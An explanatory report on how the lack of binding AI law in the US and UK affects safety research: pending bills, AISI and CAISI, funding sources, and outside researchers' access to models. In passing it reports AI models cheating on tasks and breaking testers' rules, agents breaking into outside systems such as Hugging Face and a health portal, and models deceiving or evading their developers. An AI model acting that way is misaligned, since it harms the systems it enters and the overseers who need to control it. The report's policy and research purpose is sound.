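# How the absence of binding national AI regulation shapes conditions for safety research

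## Which countries lack binding AI rules, and what does safety research need?

AI safety researchers try to find, measure, explain or reduce the harm that AI systems may cause. Some try to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend (alignment), some study how it arrives at its answers (interpretability), and others test what it can do and tends to do (evaluation) or build safeguards against misuse. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies train these models and largely decide who else may examine them.

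Several countries central to AI, especially the United States and the United Kingdom, have no national law requiring developers to do safety research or to let others do it. Researchers there depend on company promises, agreements with government, US state laws, and older statutes not written with AI in mind.

A typical example of safety research is a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and funds such research. The study examined what the institute calls cheating, when a model goes outside its assigned task or breaks the testers' explicit rules. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), the findings suggest that as models become more capable, their cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging, particularly in cybersecurity.

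Binding regulation means rules with legal force, and breaking them can lead to a penalty or an order. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can enforce as law. Twenty AI companies made one, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in Seoul in May 2024. A company that drops these commitments may be embarrassed, but it can't be fined for doing so. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares the commitments with later statutes.

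### Five things the research needs

A study like the one on cheating needs money, models, computing power, legal permission and freedom to publish.

Safety research needs money mostly for salaries, and people who can do this work can usually also get a job at a developer. Access to models is harder to get. Anyone can pay to send questions to a released model, and that may be enough to catch it cheating. Finding out why it cheats generally requires access to its internals, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but for most leading models only the developer has this access. Only the developer can let someone test a model before its release. Researchers also need computing power because they may have to run a model thousands of times, or retrain it, on expensive chips.

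Access to a model does not guarantee legal permission to test it. A tester who tries to get dangerous instructions out of a model may break the developer's terms of use, and one who probes the company's servers may commit a crime. Freedom to publish comes last, and a researcher who has the other four can still lose it, for example by signing a contract that gives the developer a veto over the results.

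A national law could supply all of these or none. The list is useful for reading the American bills, because a bill can place heavy duties on developers and do very little for an academic who wants to study their models.

### The United States

The US Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. On December 2, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

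The federal government has a testing office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), published in November, uses a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Developers take part in CAISI's testing voluntarily. CSIS found that by June 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-deployment testing, in which people outside the developer evaluate a model before its public release. An executive order of June 2,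 2026 called for a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Two days after that order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework stating which severe risks they test for and how they manage them. They would also have to disclose their risk assessments before each release and give licensed auditors full access to records, staff and systems every six months. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies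 build models, though not how people use them. The audit and transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, as would the freeze on state law. The draft would also write CAISI into law with $300 million over three years, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Most of the criticism concerned preemption, the override of state law by federal law. Two software trade associations supported the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen and the union federation AFL-CIO were among its critics. The chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

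The draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if filed whole, so its sponsors broke it up. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The frontier-safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. That bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

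The FRONTIER Act imposes greater duties on larger developers. The tiers and penalties below come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents such as stolen weights or loss of control.
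- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the previous 36 months, must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, must in addition retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which can see unredacted material at any time.

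If such an organization concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for 45 days and by final order for 90. Renewal would require a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

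The details of a law's text matter more for safety research than its headline penalties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as "deploying" it, so a developer could share an unreleased model with testers without triggering the duties that come with a release. The Act also does not treat a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident by itself if it happens in an experiment designed to provoke deception, which avoids discouraging developers from running such experiments.

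Other parts of the bill look weaker. The verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. There is no agreed method for estimating these for a new model, so the bill depends on results that safety research has not yet produced. The new Under Secretary who would write the detailed rules may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This is an odd choice because better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

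The bill would address some of the five needs by giving auditors and licensed verifiers access to models and internal records, and by requiring some findings to be published. None of the nine sections in the official summary funds research grants, provides computing power, or protects independent researchers who test a model without the developer's permission. The first safety frameworks would be due no earlier than a year after enactment.

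The July version had already narrowed preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. This won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized the June draft, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. On November 19 Trahan went further and published an outline for a federal floor, which would let state laws more protective than the federal one survive. The full text had still not appeared ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,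 Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Her position is stronger than it was in June. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump keeps the veto, and neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for a frontier-safety law but calls its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

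The FRONTIER Act also competes with other proposals. A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require pre-release review by the National Security Agency, which would have 30 days for the evaluation and possibly 30 more, MeriTalk reported. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants to give the Homeland Security Department power to order a shutdown and is also drafting a testing and audit bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent systems outright and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

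### The United Kingdom

Britain's governing party, Labour, has not passed the AI law it promised. Its 2024 election manifesto pledged binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. A legal summary on Mondaq called the subject "conspicuous in its absence" and noted that the government was instead adding AI provisions to other bills, such as powers to let firms try out new products under controlled conditions.

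In October 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said the government would only consider, explore or look at the measures it proposed. She said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

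There is some evidence of a firmer intention. That month the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause in that form, government testers would be much closer to having a legal right of access. No such right existed in November, when *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The list also includes independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

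AISI therefore relies on developers' permission to test their models. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It gets early access to major American models, ITPro reported. But it has no legal power to require access, so a developer could refuse, delay or set conditions.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that AI was close to a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. The response he announced still relied on companies' consent. He asked them to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Dedicated domestic legislation is to wait for international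 agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Some members of Parliament have pushed for faster regulation. Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent systems, and members of the House of Lords proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centers. The government rejected the shutdown powers, according to Mondaq.

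### Japan, Canada, Australia, India and the contrast cases

A country can pass an AI law that isn't binding regulation by the definition above, as Japan did in May 2025. Its AI Promotion Act creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, calls on companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets officials investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but it contains no penalties.

Canada came closer to binding rules with its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have set enforceable requirements for "high-impact" systems. The bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament suspended. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said the government would not bring it back wholesale.

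Australia proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mainly on existing law. That may change. In November 2026, Information Age reported plans for tougher rules after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary and advise against a separate AI law for now.

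The European Union, South Korea and China do have binding national or EU-wide rules, though of very different kinds.

| Jurisdiction | Main rules | What a developer must do | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | AI Act; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks of the most capable models; report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
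| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Manage the risks of systems above a computing threshold; label AI-generated content | Up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), after a grace period |
| China | No single AI law; the 2023 measures on generative AI services and related rules | For public services able to sway opinion, pass a security assessment and register the algorithm | Orders to correct or suspend the service; fines under other statutes |

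The maximum Korean fine would be trivial for a frontier developer. China's 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in China and exclude research systems that the public cannot use.

### Why "unregulated" is the wrong word

An AI developer in San Francisco is subject to several state laws. California and New York require the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation. The federal government has tried to override such laws without an act of Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stressed that neither is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC disputes that the president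 or the commission can override state law. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

General laws on consumer protection, privacy, civil rights and copyright also apply to AI companies, as do ordinary negligence claims. Developers must also follow foreign rules where they sell their products, so an American developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must comply with the AI Act there. Export controls can suddenly cut off access to a model. According to CSIS, the US government used them on June 12, 2026 to block non-citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

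Few of these laws help researchers, and several restrict what they may do. The June directive applied to foreign scientists as well as foreign customers. Contract law binds testers to the terms of use they accept when they open an account, and employees to the confidentiality agreements they sign when they join a developer. Computer-misuse statutes punish unauthorized access even when the intruder hopes to report a flaw. Mondaq reported that the British government plans to update its 1990 statute through a National Security Bill that would better enable cybersecurity professionals to secure computer systems. Until a reform takes effect, a British researcher who enters an AI company's systems without permission risks prosecution under the existing act.

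## Who pays for safety research when no law requires it?

Nobody in the United States or the United Kingdom has a legal duty to pay for AI safety research. Funding for researchers outside AI developers has still grown very quickly, mostly because of a few private donors. Researchers can also get money from developers, from government institutes such as AISI and CAISI, and from public agencies that fund science in general. These funders differ a lot in how fast they pay and how much control they have over the work.

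### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Some of these grants run for two or three years, so researchers will not spend all the money in the year it is announced.

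A few organizations receive a large part of the funding. Coefficient approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive their developers. They recommended another $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The three grants total nearly $300 million.

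Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than open applications, so it helps a great deal if its staff already know the applicant, and they can then move very fast. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. People early in their careers go through open calls and wait longer, up to six weeks for money to change careers and up to three months for training programs and similar projects.

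A funder this large can decide much of what the field works on. When Open Philanthropy (2025) invited proposals for technical safety research, it listed 21 research areas, starred its favorites, and marked others for which it would set a high bar. It advised applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those with the high bar. Applicants who disagree have few other funders to approach. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If these grantmakers all overlook a line of research, it may go unfunded.

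The other private funders, except the OpenAI Foundation, are much smaller. The figures below are rough estimates from public information and include some money twice because funders also give through one another.

| Funder | Source of the money | Estimated scale | How researchers get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $266 million for AI risk from 2018 to June 2026, two thirds of it in the last six months | Longview usually makes the approach; occasional open calls |
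| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | Up to $100 million in 2026 | Mostly through its own research; it leaves most unsolicited proposals unanswered |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $20–40 million in 2026 | A yearly application round, plus faster grants of up to about $400,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Many donors | About $6 million a year in the past | Applications for $5,000–$200,000, with possible delays while it changes leadership |

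A research group can avoid depending on one donor by combining several. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025, which let it plan to double its research team from 15 people to more than 30. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the main supporters were Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the science foundation Schmidt Sciences, a Washington research center, and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. FAR.AI believes this variety protects its independence. It probably does, although one of the five funders gets its support from companies whose models FAR.AI studies.

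### Developers' own money

Developers pay for safety research mainly by employing people to do it. Neither American nor British law requires a developer to report how much it spends on safety research, so nobody can compare the companies' safety budgets with each other or with Coefficient's grants. Researchers get this money by being hired, and their employer then chooses the projects and can move them to other work at any time.

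Developers also fund outside researchers. OpenAI started a Safety Fellowship in 2026, and Anthropic has a similar program that gives independent researchers money, mentors and computing power. Its fellows usually publish their work, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Google places students in its research teams for several months, and Microsoft and Meta give grants through academic partnerships. A company that selects the fellows and supplies their mentors can influence which questions they study, even if it never interferes with their results.

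The OpenAI Foundation is somewhere between a developer and a philanthropy because it is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It owns 26% of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026. It gave only $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It promised at least $1 billion for 2026 across all its causes.

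Safety researchers will get only part of that. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's "AI resilience" program, which has four parts: biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of the models themselves. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants under this program, but did not say how much each part would get. A further promise of $25 billion covers both resilience and medical research, though WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) noted that it came with no time frame.

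Zaremba wants the money to support, among other things, independent institutions that evaluate model safety. This creates a conflict of interest, because the foundation's board is also in charge of OpenAI's business. An evaluator with a foundation grant would be judging its funder's main asset whenever it tested an OpenAI model. The foundation could reduce the problem by giving long grants that it can't end early, or by letting someone else choose the evaluators.

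### Government institutes

AISI had a budget of £66 million in 2025/26. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), plans to give it £60 million in each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). The department describes this as enough to maintain current operations. Inflation will reduce what the money buys, and the models AISI has to test will become more capable over the same period.

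CAISI has much less money. For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. Federal Budget IQ quotes the congressional statement, which allows "up to $10,000,000" of this for CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received the full $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years.

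AISI's £60 million is about $80 million, roughly eight times CAISI's funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six, which does not match the official figures, and reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. This division of effort is strange because most of the companies whose models they test are American. Other countries also spend less than Britain. Canada started its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

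Almost everyone involved in funding CAISI seems to think it needs more money. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, asked the House to raise NIST's AI funding. President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 would increase CAISI's budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Obernolte's June draft offered $300 million over three years, but his separate bill to establish CAISI in law provides only $20 million a year. He told a hearing in July that the real need was probably closer to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he had proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

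Hiring is one reason to want more money. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more at private companies. The request includes 34 new AI posts. The increase would fund CAISI's own evaluations and research, so academics seeking grants would gain little from it directly.

AISI gives grants to outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, took two to four weeks to shortlist an applicant. The applicant then spent about two weeks completing the proposal with an AISI "research sponsor", and AISI decided within another four weeks (UK AI Security Institute, 2025). The whole process took at most about ten weeks, which is fast for a government. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on agreed milestones. A university can cover salaries while it waits, but a new nonprofit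 may not be able to.

The research sponsor also gives AISI some influence over a project before it begins, which may well improve the work, since the sponsors know the field. A government can exert much more control over its own institute. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

### Public science agencies

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the usual source of money for American academics who have no contact with AI companies or their donors. In fiscal 2024 it was the largest federal funder of university research in computer science, according to the House Science Committee. Other scientists review each proposal, and NSF tries to give an answer within six months. The review makes it harder for any one official or donor to impose a favorite theory, but by the time a grant for testing a particular model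 arrives, the developer may have replaced that model.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives its program managers more control. They set a technical goal and hire teams to reach it. The GARD program, for example, worked on defending machine-learning systems against deceptive inputs.

For fiscal 2027, President Trump asked Congress for $4.0 billion for NSF, a cut of $4.8 billion. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $7 billion, a cut of about 20%, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). Both figures cover all of NSF's work, very little of which concerns AI safety. Either cut would still affect the field, because NSF grants help train the doctoral students whom Coefficient's grantees and the developers later hire.

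Open Philanthropy, the largest private donor, helped fund NSF's program on the safety of learning systems, which made its first awards in 2023. A researcher who applied to the government to avoid Open Philanthropy's money could still have received it.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project combines public and private money on a larger scale. AISI launched this fund for alignment research in July 2025 with over £15 million (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, and AISI awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

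Academics, nonprofits and companies could apply. They had six weeks to submit an expression of interest and heard a week later whether they were shortlisted. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks on a full application with a research sponsor. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* (2025) scheduled decisions for November 5–19, three to four months after the launch. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000, and some included free computing power. As with the Challenge Fund, AISI pays in arrears, and *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows advance payment only in exceptional cases.

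At the average grant size, OpenAI's money pays for about 12 of the 60 projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the grant did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only increased the number of vetted projects that the fund could support. This is believable because OpenAI announced its contribution in February, after experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals, so it had little opportunity to steer the first round toward its own interests.

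The subject matter also limits the conflict. The fund supports research in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, and OpenAI has no obvious commercial reason to want a particular answer about the mathematics of overseeing a system smarter than its overseer, for example. It would have a commercial interest in the findings if the fund paid for investigations of its products.

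The larger worry is the independence of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) itself. AISI says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all contribute to the fund. It also needs permission from OpenAI and Anthropic to test their unreleased models. An official about to publish an embarrassing result on one of those models would know that the company could withdraw both AISI's access and its own contribution. That knowledge could influence the official without any threat from the company, and the influence would be hard to detect from outside.

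Another weakness of voluntary funding is that the funder can change its plans. In February the government said a second round of the fund would open in the summer of 2026. A later notice on the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says the institute is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A research group that had planned its hiring around a second round would have had no legal claim to one.

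### Does scrutiny of AI companies depend on their share prices?

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI brought in two outside organizations, including Redwood Research, to analyze the breach. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in the same interview that organizations like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

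Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded more broadly from this interview that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a "derivative" of what the AI companies are worth. In finance, a derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. On this view, if AI shares fell, funding for this scrutiny would fall too.

Most of the money that safety researchers have received so far came from outside the AI industry. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

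The claim fits the money that may come next much better. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that this would be worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. KSL reported that the same pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. The pledge's value rose because investors put a much higher price on the company.

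Anthropic also plans to set aside 5% of its shares for a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' share donations with its own shares. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until the spring of 2027, so the listing has not yet produced much cash. The OpenAI Foundation depends even more on one company, since nearly all of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

It is also unclear how much of this wealth will go to safety research. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of their assets each year, they would give about $40 billion. But many of these donors care more about global health, poverty or animal welfare. Even 2% of the $40 billion would provide $800 million a year for AI safety, not far below Coefficient's expected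 commitments for 2026.

Funders are already acting on the expectation of this money. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding now partly because a wave of new donations may come, and research groups need time to hire and plan before it does. It also cites rapid progress and fast-growing revenue at AI companies as signs that very powerful systems may come soon, which makes the work more urgent. Success in the AI industry can therefore increase safety funding before anyone sells shares to donate. If the new donations never come, some groups may have hired more people than they can keep.

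A fall in funding would do the most harm right after a serious accident, when investors might sell AI shares just as the public wanted more outside investigations. Donors can guard against this by selling some of their shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere, and grantmakers can pay for several years in advance. Redwood's two-year and Epoch's three-year grants would outlast a bad quarter on the stock market, though perhaps not a long slump.

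Anthropic's wealth also creates a conflict of interest for grantmakers that hope to receive some of it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger rejects the label "Anthropic Foundation" and says Coefficient lacks the same personal stake in the rivalry between the two companies.

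Moving the Moskovitz stake dealt with the most direct conflict. Future gifts are a harder problem, because a grantmaker that expects billions from Anthropic's staff has a reason to avoid funding Anthropic's harshest critics. That is a reason to watch what Coefficient funds, but it doesn't show that Coefficient has favored Anthropic. Journalism about the subject is also affected, since Transformer, which reported many of these ties, discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder.

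### Does the field need a law to get money?

The growth in funding since 2024 is good evidence that safety research can attract a lot of money without a legal mandate. If Coefficient meets its 2026 target, its yearly commitments will have grown about sixfold in two years. The $352 million it committed in August is more than AISI's planned budget for the next four years, about $320 million in total. Critics of regulation can fairly say that no legislature has offered the field anything comparable.

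They can also point out that a law doesn't guarantee funding. Congress established the National Science Foundation by statute in 1950, and the president has still proposed cutting its budget by more than half. The FRONTIER Act provides no research grants.

But the sixfold growth depended heavily on one couple deciding to give away their fortune and on their advisers taking AI risk seriously long before most people did. Britain has no equivalent donor, and a country that followed the American example could not count on finding one. Berger, who does not present philanthropy as a replacement for government, told Smith that it can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it has trained.

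A law can also fund safety work without public money. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to pay for yearly audits, even if their share prices fell or donors lost interest. This would provide a steady income for one kind of safety work, but it would also create a conflict of interest familiar from financial auditing, because companies would pay their own auditors. The bill's licensing rules would have to control that conflict, and they might not succeed.

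Private funders leave some useful work unfunded. Coefficient Giving says it will keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets, and that its main limit is staff time. More donations would not immediately fix this, because someone still has to find and judge the projects. Small or unfashionable projects by people unknown to grantmakers are probably the most likely to be missed.

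Some of the missing work also doesn't suit donors who want quick results. Reliable tests and technical standards take years of measurement, and anyone can use them once they exist, so no single company or donor has much reason to pay for them. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers call such standards and tests prerequisites for an effective federal framework. NIST does this kind of work, but Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone equals 16 years of the current budget of CAISI, NIST's AI center.

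Research on how AI affects jobs and democracy has its own donors, though they give less. Ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, started Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program, in October 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). That averages $100 million a year across democracy, education, the humanities, labor and security, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

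Even with $160 million, Resolution will need developers' permission to study their unreleased systems, because donors cannot buy a legal right to examine a model.

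## How do outside researchers get access to AI models?

Most outside research on frontier models uses the products that ordinary customers buy. Some researchers get free credits for those products, and a few test unreleased models by invitation. Researchers who need access to a model's internals generally study open-weight models, on their own chips or on chips that a public program lends them.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), developers usually negotiate a separate contract each time they give outside researchers access beyond the public product. The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the research.

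| Route | What the researcher gets | Questions it suits | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary paid use | The released model with its safeguards on | How does the product behave, and can users get around its safeguards? | Filters and rate limits; no testing before release |
| Credit programs | Usually the same access, free or cheaper | The same questions, with more tests | Credits run out or expire |
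| Invited testing | Whatever the contract grants, often an unreleased model | What could the model do without its safeguards? | The developer picks the testers and sets the terms |
| Public computing allocations | Time on powerful chips | Does retraining remove a harmful behavior? | Chips alone don't open a closed model |
| Open-weight models | The weights | What happens inside a model when it misbehaves? | The closed models may behave differently |

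### Credit programs and the wait after an award

OpenAI and Anthropic have programs that give researchers credits for their APIs, which let software send prompts to a model. Other programs offer seats in a shared workspace, and many serve scientists in general. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot allocates public computing power.

A researcher applies to the provider, which checks eligibility and makes an award. Someone then has to activate the account, and the researcher's university may have to approve the intended use. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) calls the distance between an award and approved research use the "authorization gap".

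Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected the public terms of 15 access pathways on September 19, 2026. Ten met the study's criteria: six from developers, three from universities or a consortium, and the NAIRR pilot. Three others had closed to applicants, and the pages for Google's and Amazon's general cloud credits did not explicitly mention AI.

Nine of the ten programs stated at least one eligibility condition, and five admitted only certain types of institution. The terms were much vaguer about what happened after the award. Six programs did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results, though some counted the awards they had made. Five to seven did not specify who was responsible for how the access was used. In eight or nine, the terms did not make clear that a researcher could begin the intended work after the award without further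 action by the university. This count includes unclear cases, so it is not a count of programs in which universities blocked researchers.

Lavinda found only three hidden requirements across the ten programs, having expected many. These were steps that the eligibility rules did not mention and that the researcher could not complete alone.

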